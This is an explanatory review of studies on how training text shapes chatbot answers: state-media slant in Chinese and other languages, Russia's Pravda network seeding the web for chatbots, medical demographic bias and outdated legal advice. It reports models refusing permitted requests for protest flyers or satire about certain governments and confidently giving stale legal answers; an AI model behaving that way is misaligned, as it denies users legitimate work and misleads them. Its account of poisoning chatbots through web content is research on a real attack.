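A larger test used language models to judge answers to 828 questions about six countries. The judges rated the Chinese answer about China more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the larger gap. Most of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese state media tends to defend other authoritarian governments. There was no clear pattern for English-speaking countries.

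These percentages measure how consistent the difference is, not how big it is. If every Chinese answer were one adjective warmer than its English counterpart, the score would be 100%. Fortune (2026) reports the figures accurately, but a reader could easily misread 88.2% as meaning that Claude Opus is extremely pro-China in Chinese.

The fifth study used questions that real people had asked, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It drew 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. People who share their conversations may not be typical users, but the gap isn't limited to questions written by political scientists.

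About half of the requests about Chinese politics in the WildChat sample were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. Only 30% were for information or an opinion. Many people who receive a slanted answer may therefore hand it in or publish it under their own names.

### Thirty-seven countries

China could be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 other countries. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway. Each country's media probably supply most of the text about its politics in that language. Spanish would be much less useful, because a model can learn about one Spanish-speaking country's government from another country's newspapers.

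The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

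The pattern held up in most of the obvious checks. It also appeared with five other measures of media control, and with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. With Chinese as the comparison, it appeared for every model except Claude Sonnet. The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, so answers in Turkmen or Vietnamese aren't simply more favorable to every government. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

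### How much of the gap comes from the state?

Of the six studies, only the Llama experiment changed the training text and held everything else fixed, so only it shows that state media can cause a slant. The bilingual tests show that the language of the question changes the answer, but not why, and the study of 37 countries found only a correlation.

The main rival explanation is culture. People in China may write warmly about their country without any official telling them to. The Llama experiment partly supports this, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable, even after the researchers removed those that matched state-coordinated media. Some of the gap in commercial models therefore probably comes from Chinese text in general. But ordinary web pages in China aren't independent of the state either, because the people who write them live with censorship and pick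 up official language.

The other countries provide a little evidence that national pride isn't the whole explanation, since Norwegian answers don't flatter Norway. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more text online, and their citizens may be more used to complaining about politicians in public. With only 37 countries, it is hard to separate the effect of a free press from these other differences.

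Post-training is another possibility. A company may have fewer Chinese-speaking raters, or ones with different views, or it may have done most of its political post-training in English. Bladon and Bent found that post-training can change a model's view of China a lot. None of the six studies rules out post-training as a cause for ChatGPT or Claude, because outsiders can't inspect these models before that stage. A model might also answer Chinese prompts as if the user lived in China.

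Using language models as judges doesn't seem to have affected the results much. The human assistants and the model judge gave similar figures for GPT-3.5 (75.3% and 72.6%), although the questions weren't identical. Correcting the model judges' verdicts with a sample of human ones made little difference, as did replacing Claude Opus with GPT-4o as the judge of Claude's answers.

Waight and colleagues argue that state media control is the explanation that best fits all six studies together, though they don't claim that any one study settles the matter. They seem right that there is an effect, but how much of the gap it accounts for is unknown. Measuring this would require training a large model twice, once with the state's text and once without it, which they consider far too expensive.

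### Criticism that nobody could publish

Governments can also influence a corpus by keeping material out of it. The researchers point out in Good Authority that when a country forbids its media to criticise the government, the training data in its language will probably contain less criticism.

Censorship can have a bigger effect than propaganda. In the earlier example of a ministry's response to a flood, 54% of the documents were favourable, and tripling the ministry's output raised that to 68%. Suppose there were originally 100 documents, and censors instead deleted 30 of the 45 critical ones written by people outside the ministry. The favourable share would rise to 77%.

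Censorship is also much harder to detect, because an auditor can search a corpus for official phrases but not for articles that nobody dared to write. The 1.64% in CulturaX therefore measures only one of the two ways the state affects the corpus.

One way to study the missing text is to compare a censored source with an uncensored one of the same kind. Two members of the team, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had already done this before chatbots became popular. Their 2021 paper, *Censorship of online encyclopedias*, compared Baidu Baike, an encyclopaedia run by a Chinese company, with Chinese-language Wikipedia as material for training language software. Both sources are encyclopaedias in the same language, so neither the language nor the type of writing can explain much of the difference between them. But they have different contributors, so censorship may not explain all of it.

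### Do newer models still do it?

The researchers tested the models in the *Nature* paper between late 2023 and early 2025, and companies had essentially retired nearly all of them by the time it came out. The researchers therefore repeated several of the studies on newer models and put the results on a website.

*Model Audit*, the page on the bilingual test, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models from different companies judged the responses, an improvement on the paper's single judge. The tested models are no longer the newest, but the gap had at least persisted through two years of changes in how companies train their models.

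Unlike the paper, the website leaves out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. The paper treated a refusal like any other answer, and it usually lost the comparison. Leaving refusals out gives a cleaner measure of slant, but it may well remove the most sensitive questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows a weakness of the bilingual test. Its Chinese answers about China won only 59% of the time, which looks like a small bias. The reason is that its English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's political system in the government's own terms. To compare models with each other, *Cross-Model Audit* puts all nine on a single scale, using the formula

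P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

where *s* is a model's score for favourability in a given language. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 40 times the odds of the average model. Its answer should therefore win about 40 comparisons out of 41. A bilingual test can miss a slant completely if it is equally strong in both languages.

*Cross-National Audit* reports that the results for other countries also hold under the same change in how refusals are handled. That change matters more here for some models, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions while GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%.

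*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models have also memorised more of the state's phrases than older ones. This is unsurprising, because larger models generally memorise more. But part of the increase could come from the test, because only the new models received an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within each model is more reliable, and it still shows more memorisation of the state phrases.

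The team ran these replications itself, so other people's tests are a useful check. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, in Traditional Chinese and English. Fifteen took inconsistent positions in the two languages. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, had perfect scores in both, so a company can apparently avoid the problem on a particular subject.

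NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims that favour China. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. They attribute the difference to the sources and systems that the chatbots rely on in each language. Those may include web pages that a chatbot looks up, so we can't tell from this result how much of the difference comes from training.

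Companies could close the gap between languages, for example by internally translating every question into English. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove a visible symptom of the influence but not the influence itself. It would also make the influence harder to study, because the gap is the main thing outsiders can measure.

### Vaccine schedules and the conditions for influence

In a supplement to the paper, Waight and colleagues tested a kind of institutional text besides state media: official childhood vaccination schedules. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose.

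The American answer was the most common one in every language, and the models gave it 64.8% to 77.8% of the time. Many countries recommend the same age as the United States, but even when the recommendations differed, the models gave the American answer 50.8% to 68.8% of the time.

GPT-4o was more likely to follow a country's own schedule if few people elsewhere spoke its language. For recommendations that differ from the American ones, Waight and colleagues estimate that the model gave the local answer 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and 16.8% of the time if 98% did. They take this as evidence that a health ministry has more influence on a model when most of the language's speakers live in its country.

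There is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. The questions didn't name a country, so the model had to infer the parent's country, which is easier in a language that only one country uses. Either way, even in the most favourable case, a parent who asks in the national language will get a wrong answer 83% of the time when the local schedule differs from the American one.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence under three conditions:

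1. It produces a large share of the text on a subject.
2. It words its key ideas consistently, so that a model picks them up easily.
3. It writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country.

All three hypotheses fit the way a model blends its sources, but the studies tested only parts of them. China doesn't fit the third very well because, although about 71% of Chinese speakers live on the mainland, there is plenty of Chinese text. If that hypothesis is right, the strongest effects should be in smaller languages with an equally controlled press.

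### Refusing to criticise governments

A chatbot can also protect a government by declining to criticise it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested this in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It chose four leaders or institutions in each of ten places and put seven requests about each one to ten models from six companies, repeating each request five times. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

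The models refused 34% of requests for a protest flyer or satirical limerick about the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the other places. When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Some models said they had a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles.

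This could be inherited bias, but the Board says it can't determine whether the cause is training data, efforts to align the models, deliberate restrictions or some combination. Fortune presents the finding as another form of the problem that Waight and colleagues describe. There are two reasons to doubt that state media is the main cause. All the Board's questions were in English, where the effect of Chinese state media should be weakest. And the models' answers didn't seem to favor the restrictive governments. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support the permissive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, but they often gave the danger as the reason.

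That looks more like caution learned in post-training, perhaps from examples about keeping users safe. This is only a guess, because the Board points out that a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable. Ten places is also a small sample, and the Board chose them deliberately rather than at random. Whatever the cause, a Thai dissident abroad who wants help with a flyer is worse off than a British dissident.

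### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, may be a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by filling the web with falsehoods, which would reach chatbots through their training data or the search engines they use.

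*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, found much less. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four did both, using a Pravda link to back up the claim.

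Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its rules for classifying answers. They also say it treated chatbots that repeated a claim in order to flag it as disinformation like those that endorsed it, and used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. That last criticism seems to matter, because the type of question made a big difference in their own test:

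| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Written to match obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| About well-known, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mostly "data voids", which are subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered. If the only pages about an alleged laboratory in Armenia are on Pravda sites, a chatbot that searches the web will find those pages. They also note that few people would ask such a question.

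Their study is small, and the two explanations can both be true. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to write about topics nobody else covers, so the influence could be deliberate even if it works only on those topics. NewsGuard's report had also been public for a month, so companies may have blocked some of the sites by then.

More importantly, both sides are largely arguing about retrieval. All four chatbots could search the web, and one that links to a Pravda page has almost certainly just found it that way. The link tells us little about what the model learned in pretraining, because a false claim learned there would appear without a link. Linking to Pravda and supporting false claims also seem to be separate problems, since nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini may have learned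 those claims in training, found them on other sites, or simply agreed with the question. We can't tell which from the published counts.

The Pravda network also probably has less effect in pretraining than China's newspapers, because it publishes largely in English, where it competes with an enormous amount of other writing about Russia and Ukraine. China's scripted news is in Chinese, and censors have removed much of the competing writing in that language.

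## Do medical chatbots repeat the biases of medical records and literature?

Medical chatbots repeat these biases to some extent, but they don't simply copy what doctors have written. They often give different advice about patients who differ only in race, income or gender identity, and some of these differences resemble known faults in medicine. However, in the few studies that compare a model's answers with its training text, the two often don't match.

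### What medicine puts into writing

Some medical texts contain rules that doctors have since abandoned. In 2009, US researchers published a formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test that multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 scored 20.9, which made their kidneys look healthier and put them above the usual cut-off of 20 for joining the transplant waiting list. In 2021, the main US kidney organisations recommended a formula without race, but the many articles that used the old one are still available as training data.

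Guidelines, which announce such changes, are a very small part of the medical text available. For *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues built a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens. Clinical guidelines made up about 0.03% of it, and research articles and abstracts made up nearly all the rest. The researchers kept only English text, which leaves out much of what doctors in non-English-speaking countries write about patients. Chatbots gave American answers about other countries' vaccine schedules, which suggests that such gaps can affect advice.

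Medical research covers some patients better than others. Clinical trials have often enrolled too few women, older people and members of ethnic minorities. An article can therefore report accurately how well a drug worked in a trial and still mislead patients who differ from the trial's participants. Case reports are skewed toward unusual cases because journals prefer them.

Hospital notes contain judgements as well as facts. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, counted words in notes from a Boston hospital. "Refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about White patients. The word may be accurate each time, but it leaves out why the patient said no. Soetan cites an experiment in which such wording in a patient's chart influenced doctors' attitudes and treatment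 decisions.

Notes can also lack information. TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI* reports research showing that US doctors are less likely to test Black patients than white patients for conditions such as sepsis. Privacy rules keep most hospital notes out of chatbots' training data, so these faults matter mainly for specialised medical models.

### Advice that changes with the patient's description

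*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025) is the best-known test of chatbots' medical advice. Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions with the same symptoms. One version included no personal details, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich.

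Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes.

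This is strong evidence that the descriptions changed the advice, because nothing else differed between versions. It doesn't show where the models learned to respond this way. Some of the differences may be defensible, since a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient but send someone with housing home to rest. It is much harder to justify giving richer patients more scans on medical grounds.

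Some of the same researchers later ran a similar test on digestive complaints. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 34 versions of each of 100 cases and asked four questions about each version, which produced 136,000 answers. The clearest differences were in mental-health referrals. The odds of a referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no description, and 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients. If the models referred 20% of patients with no description, odds 1.49 times as high would mean referring about 27% of low-income patients.

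Poor and homeless people have higher rates of mental illness, so a model could have learned this association from accurate research. But a patient with bowel symptoms may wait longer for a diagnosis if the first suggestion is to see a psychiatrist.

### Chinese models

If models simply absorbed the habits of their country's medicine, models from the same country should have similar biases. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three popular Chinese models: Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie and Baichuan. They first asked the models to invent patients for teaching medical students, and compared the 8,289 usable cases with national surveys. The models disagreed widely about who has high blood pressure:

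| Source | Patients from an ethnic minority | Patients with little education |
|---|---|---|
| National survey | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen | 20.2% | 17.8% |
| Ernie | 1.5% | 90.9% |
| Baichuan | 0% | 33.3% |

All three companies presumably trained on a lot of the same Chinese text, so the differences probably come more from how each company selected its text and post-trained its model than from Chinese medical writing as a whole.

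Liu and colleagues also gave the models 19 cases written for medical training, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 of the cases, changing at least one of these details significantly changed how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. The only consistent difference between groups was that the models ranked the preferred diagnosis higher for insured patients.

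The models' recommendations were more one-sided. They suggested pain medication more often for men, and suggested sending patients to another hospital more often if they were poor, uninsured or from an ethnic minority. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals to treat, but some could be attempts to find the patient more specialised care.

### Debunked claims about race

In an early study by Omiye and colleagues (2023), summarised in *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four commercial models repeated false claims about race, such as that Black and white people have different lung capacities and pain thresholds. This is probably the closest match between old medical text and chatbot advice, because medicine once taught these specific claims. But companies replaced those models long ago.

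Newer models do better on at least one measure. Wang and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2, about the risk of obesity in ten-year-olds. None used stigmatising or harmful language when the question gave no personal details. But this is a fairly easy test, because a question that doesn't mention race is less likely to prompt a false belief about it.

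*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) describes a harder kind of test, which includes questions that assume a false belief, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate more pain. A model can fail such a question just by accepting the belief.

Wang and colleagues also asked the seven models which of two children was more likely to become obese, all else being equal. Most models picked the Black or Hispanic child over the white child on most topics, and they picked the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. Black and Hispanic children in the United States do have higher rates of obesity, so the models were repeating a real statistic. But the statistic didn't apply here, because the question ruled out the differences in diet, income and surroundings that probably explain much of the gap in obesity rates.

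Western models tended to pick the rural child as the one at higher risk, while Chinese models tended to pick the urban child, even though every question was in English. Wang and colleagues note that the direction of the urban-rural difference in risk varies between countries, so each model may be repeating the medical literature of its own country, though post-training could also have produced the pattern.

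### Diseases in web text and in GPT-4's cases

Researchers have checked more directly whether models' medical associations match their training text. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched a 1.2-trillion-token corpus, built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model, for mentions of 18 diseases. They then looked for words about race within 50 words on either side. Only 8.2% of disease mentions had one. Among those that did, the mix was very different from the US population:

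| Group | Share of race words near a disease | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers often mention a patient's race only if the patient isn't white. Some of the matches probably refer to the colour black rather than to race.

They compared these figures with cases that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study by Zack and colleagues. Sometimes GPT-4 exaggerated a skew in the text. The text somewhat over-represented Black people near mentions of high blood pressure, for example, and GPT-4 over-represented them far more. In other cases the two skews were opposite. The text under-represented Hispanic people near mentions of tuberculosis, but GPT-4 over-represented them among the tuberculosis patients in its cases.

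Such a mismatch isn't very surprising, because a demographic word can appear near a disease's name without describing a patient. An article saying that researchers had neglected tuberculosis among Hispanic people would count the same as a case report about a Hispanic man with the disease. When GPT-4 writes a case, it probably relies more on case reports and teaching examples, which are a small part of the text that mentions the disease.

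GPT-4 also exaggerated accurate associations. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, note that 97% of GPT-4's patients with rheumatoid arthritis were women, compared with about 66% in reality. They found the same tendency in OLMo, an open general-purpose model, where women made up 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76% in reality.

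Part of the gap comes from the software that picks the words, which makes likely words likelier still. OLMo's software raised each probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling, so if the model had learned the true figure of 76%, the result would be

0.76^(1/0.7) / (0.76^(1/0.7) + 0.24^(1/0.7)) ≈ 84%

That accounts for a little under half of the gap. The prompts may account for some of the rest, because a model asked for an example of a patient with multiple sclerosis may reasonably describe a typical one. One such example does no harm, but a medical school that generated 1,000 practice cases this way would show its students very few men with the disease.

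### Models trained on known text

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of GPT-4's undisclosed training data by testing models trained only on The Pile. They counted how often 89 diseases appeared in that dataset near words for six racial or ethnic groups. They then measured the probability the models assigned to sentences saying, for example, that patients with a disease are usually Hispanic.

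To compare two rankings of the groups, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of groups that both rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The racial group that the models ranked first was generally a poor match for the corpus. The models ranked Hispanic patients second from last for almost every disease, while in the corpus Indigenous patients were second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases. The models' ranking hardly changed from one disease to the next, which suggests that the test mostly measured how readily the models use certain words rather than what they had learned about the diseases.

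Chen and colleagues also found almost no correlation with the real prevalence of 15 diseases, and concluded that the models lacked grounding in medical facts. But they measured prevalence as a rate within each group, while the test sentences were about which group most patients belong to. If a disease affects 10% of Indigenous Americans and 6% of white Americans, there are still about 50 times as many white patients, because the white population is much larger. A model that said the patients were usually white would be right, but would do worse in this comparison. The poor match with the corpus is more informative, because the corpus figures are also counts.

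A better way to test the effect of training text is to train similar models on different text. Maslenkova and colleagues trained three types of small model on each of three corpora, their medical one and two general web corpora, which gave nine models. They then gave the models cases of patients in pain and measured how a patient's race, age or sex changed the probability of each drug. For each group, they calculated

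net score = drugs made significantly more likely − drugs made significantly less likely

The training corpus affected what the models prescribed. Models trained on medical text tended to prescribe more pain medication when a case identified the patient as Black, while general models tended to prescribe less. For older patients, the medical models tended to prescribe fewer opioids, while the general models tended to prescribe more pain relief.

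Maslenkova and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors gave Black patients too little pain relief. The models trained on doctors' writing showed the opposite tendency, which is not what we would expect if they simply copied doctors' biases. Models may not learn what doctors do from medical journals, since many of the articles that mention race and pain criticise undertreatment.

The model's design also changed the results, sometimes reversing their direction. There was only one model for each combination, so random variation in training could explain some of these differences. The score counts drugs rather than measuring how much their probabilities changed, so a large score may reflect many small differences. The models were also tiny by current standards (124 to 179 million parameters), and the researchers suspect that larger ones would be less sensitive to design details.

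### The ClinicalBERT audit

Soetan's June 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT, a model trained on the Boston hospital notes, is the most direct challenge to the idea that models mirror their data. ClinicalBERT fills in missing words rather than writing answers. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male", and measured how the description changed the probability of words like "refused", "agitated" and "agreed".

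For 21 of the 32 statistically significant differences between White men and other groups (65.6%), the model's difference ran in the opposite direction from the one in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan concludes that the model itself generates most of the bias and that rebalancing its training data probably wouldn't be enough to remove it.

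The word counts behind this conclusion have problems. The published rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 tokens. The same arithmetic gives roughly 2,400 tokens for Hispanic patients, 13,000 for Black patients and 89,000 for White patients.

The paper's detailed tables list only 17 of the 32 differences. Of these, 16 can be compared with the word counts by race, and 13 go in the opposite direction from the notes. But if the samples were that small, seven of the 13 would have gone the other way had the word appeared once more or once less. The other six would not have, and they all involve the words "refused", "requested" or "declined".

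Even those six don't show that the bias came from somewhere other than training data:

- ClinicalBERT's developers started with a model that had already learned from other text. It could have picked up associations with the word "Black" there.
- Soetan grouped the notes by the race in each patient's file. If a note never mentions race, the model can't use it to learn what doctors write about Black patients.
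- The counts cover each word everywhere it appears, while the model predicts a word in a particular sentence. Soetan acknowledges this, and also that the inserted descriptions may be rare in real notes.

The audit is therefore reasonable evidence against simple inheritance, in which a word twice as common in one group's records becomes about twice as likely in a model's predictions for that group. The model could still inherit bias less directly, by learning from whatever text mentions a group and applying that learning elsewhere. So an institution can't predict the direction of a model's bias just by counting words in its records, and removing a visible skew from the records might leave the bias unchanged or even increase it.

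### Finding race and gender inside a model

Ahsan and colleagues looked for where OLMo represents a patient's race and gender. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns a word into a new set of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for the last word. They then asked the model for a case of multiple sclerosis and replaced the activations for the disease's name with the saved ones.

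Substituting the numbers that the model computes in a single middle layer was enough to change the patient's gender. When the researchers at least doubled the substituted numbers, every patient in the generated cases became a man, while the rest of the text stayed much the same. Race was harder to change because the model represents it in several early and middle layers.

The researchers used summaries of 1,000 hospital stays by women with anxiety to test whether these representations affect medical judgements. For the gender test, they first removed words that revealed the patient's gender. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with the female activations than with the male ones. It did so 8.25 points more often with the activations for Black than with those for white, although that figure varied a lot with the wording of the question. Stating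 the patient's race openly gave a smaller gap of 4.3 points.

This is good evidence that OLMo's internal representation of a patient's race or gender can change its medical judgement, at least slightly. It doesn't show which training documents caused this, and they may not be medical. When the researchers took activations from the word "prostate" and inserted them into sentences about nurses and secretaries, the model switched from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences. So the model seems to use much the same representation of gender in medicine as elsewhere.

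### Weak results and the comparison with doctors

Some tests find little or no bias. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which Hanna and colleagues found no significant racial bias in texts ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for patients with HIV. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* also cites work that found little difference between racial groups in the tone and readability of medical texts. But a chatbot can use the same tone with everyone and still give different advice. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, describes a test in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients.

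Other studies find differences that may be too small to matter. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who became abusive after a nurse failed to insert a drip. The plans varied with the patient's age, income and education, and those for older patients were 1.33 times as likely to mention pain management. Yet experienced nurses rated the quality of a sample of 500 plans at 4.47 out of 5 on average. Plans for urban patients scored 0.22 points higher than those for rural patients on completeness, but 0.09 points lower on safety.

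According to Wang and colleagues, reviews have found gender bias in 93.7% of the studies that looked for it in medical language models, and racial or ethnic bias in 90.9%. These figures probably overstate how often a patient would get worse advice. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, and a study that checks dozens of groups and questions is likely to find a difference somewhere. With 100,000 answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

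Doctors are biased too, and for many patients a doctor is the alternative to a chatbot. Soetan cites a 2016 study in which medical students and junior doctors who held false beliefs about Black people's bodies were more likely to underestimate Black patients' pain and recommend inadequate treatment. So a chatbot that treated patients a little unequally could be fairer than some of the doctors it advises. But doctors differ, so a second opinion may correct the first, while hospitals that use the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes.

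Bias in chatbots and doctors is hard to compare directly, because a doctor who sees the same case twice with only the patient's race changed will guess the purpose of the test. Researchers therefore have to give each version to different doctors. If each doctor judged one case, detecting a difference between referral rates of 50% and 55% would take about 1,600 doctors per version. A chatbot can answer all 32 versions in separate conversations within minutes, which helps explain why there is much more evidence of this kind about chatbots than about doctors.

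## Do advisors on policy, law and money inherit the outlook of their sources?

In law and policy, there is fairly good evidence that chatbots inherit gaps in what institutions have published. There is much less evidence that they inherit the institutions' opinions, except in the research on state media. Most studies of these subjects compare a model's answers with one another without examining its training text, so their explanations based on training data are usually guesses.

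Gaps in the training corpus lead to coverage bias, and opinions in it lead to a slant. Coverage bias occurs when the corpus contains much more about one institution's rules or standard wording than about another's, and the model gives the well-documented answer where it doesn't apply. A slant is a preference for the institution's own view. For example, if a tenant in Dublin asks how much notice a landlord must give, a chatbot with coverage bias might state the English rule, while one with a slant might state the Irish rule correctly but treat landlords' complaints about it as common sense.

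Supplying the missing information can help tell the two faults apart. The first chatbot should improve if it is given the Irish statute, but the statute wouldn't change the second chatbot's bias. The two faults can also occur together, since a government that writes nearly everything available about itself determines both what information a model has and how favourably the model describes that government.

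### Laws that have changed

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found that newer chatbots are significantly more likely to give legal advice when asked, and that any chatbot is more likely to do so if the user mentions a jurisdiction. Even on immigration, the subject with the lowest rate, 52% of responses contained legal advice.

The clearest coverage bias involves laws that changed after the model's training data was collected. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 questions written about German laws whose new versions took effect after 1 November 2024, when the models' training data had already been collected. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before January 2025 the law required a signed letter.

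ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct conclusion on 40% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither gave fully correct reasoning on any of them. The researchers told both models to decline if they lacked the information, but ChatGPT never did and Claude did only 22 times. Mostly, they confidently applied the old rule. When the researchers' software looked up the version of the law in force on the date of the case, the models reached the right conclusion 83% to 87% of the time.

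Few studies of legal or policy advice come this close to tracing a fault to training data. Parliaments publish amendments before they take effect, so the training data may have included something about the new rules, but it must have included far more about the old ones. The large improvement after the lookup also suggests that the models had no preference for the old law.

The models also struggled when the old version of a law was the right one. In one example, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017, five months before the law let officers do so without a judge. On 113 questions of this kind, three newer models reached a fully correct conclusion 35% to 50% of the time without looking anything up. They had presumably seen both versions of many of these laws, so having the right text in the training data doesn't guarantee a model will connect it with the right date.

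An old legal rule can persist in chatbots' answers for years after the law changes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law. They scored 80% to 100% on long-established principles, but on ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The amendment was about eight years old, so it probably wasn't missing from the training data. The chatbots may favor the earlier rule because decades of textbooks and judgments state it and fewer texts state the new one, as the weighted sum would predict. But by its own account the study can't establish the cause, and with only ten cases, a single answer changes a score by ten points.

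*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models also get worse at recognising overruled judgments as the cases get older. It suggests models are less able to follow old-fashioned legal language, which would be another coverage problem.

### Whose law the chatbot assumes

People often ask about their rights without saying where they live. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. They labelled by hand which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers in English assumed American rules and 53.3% of those in Chinese assumed China's:

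| Models developed in | Language of the prompt | Assumed US rules | Assumed China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| United States | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| China | English | 81.1% | 0.6% |
| China | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% |

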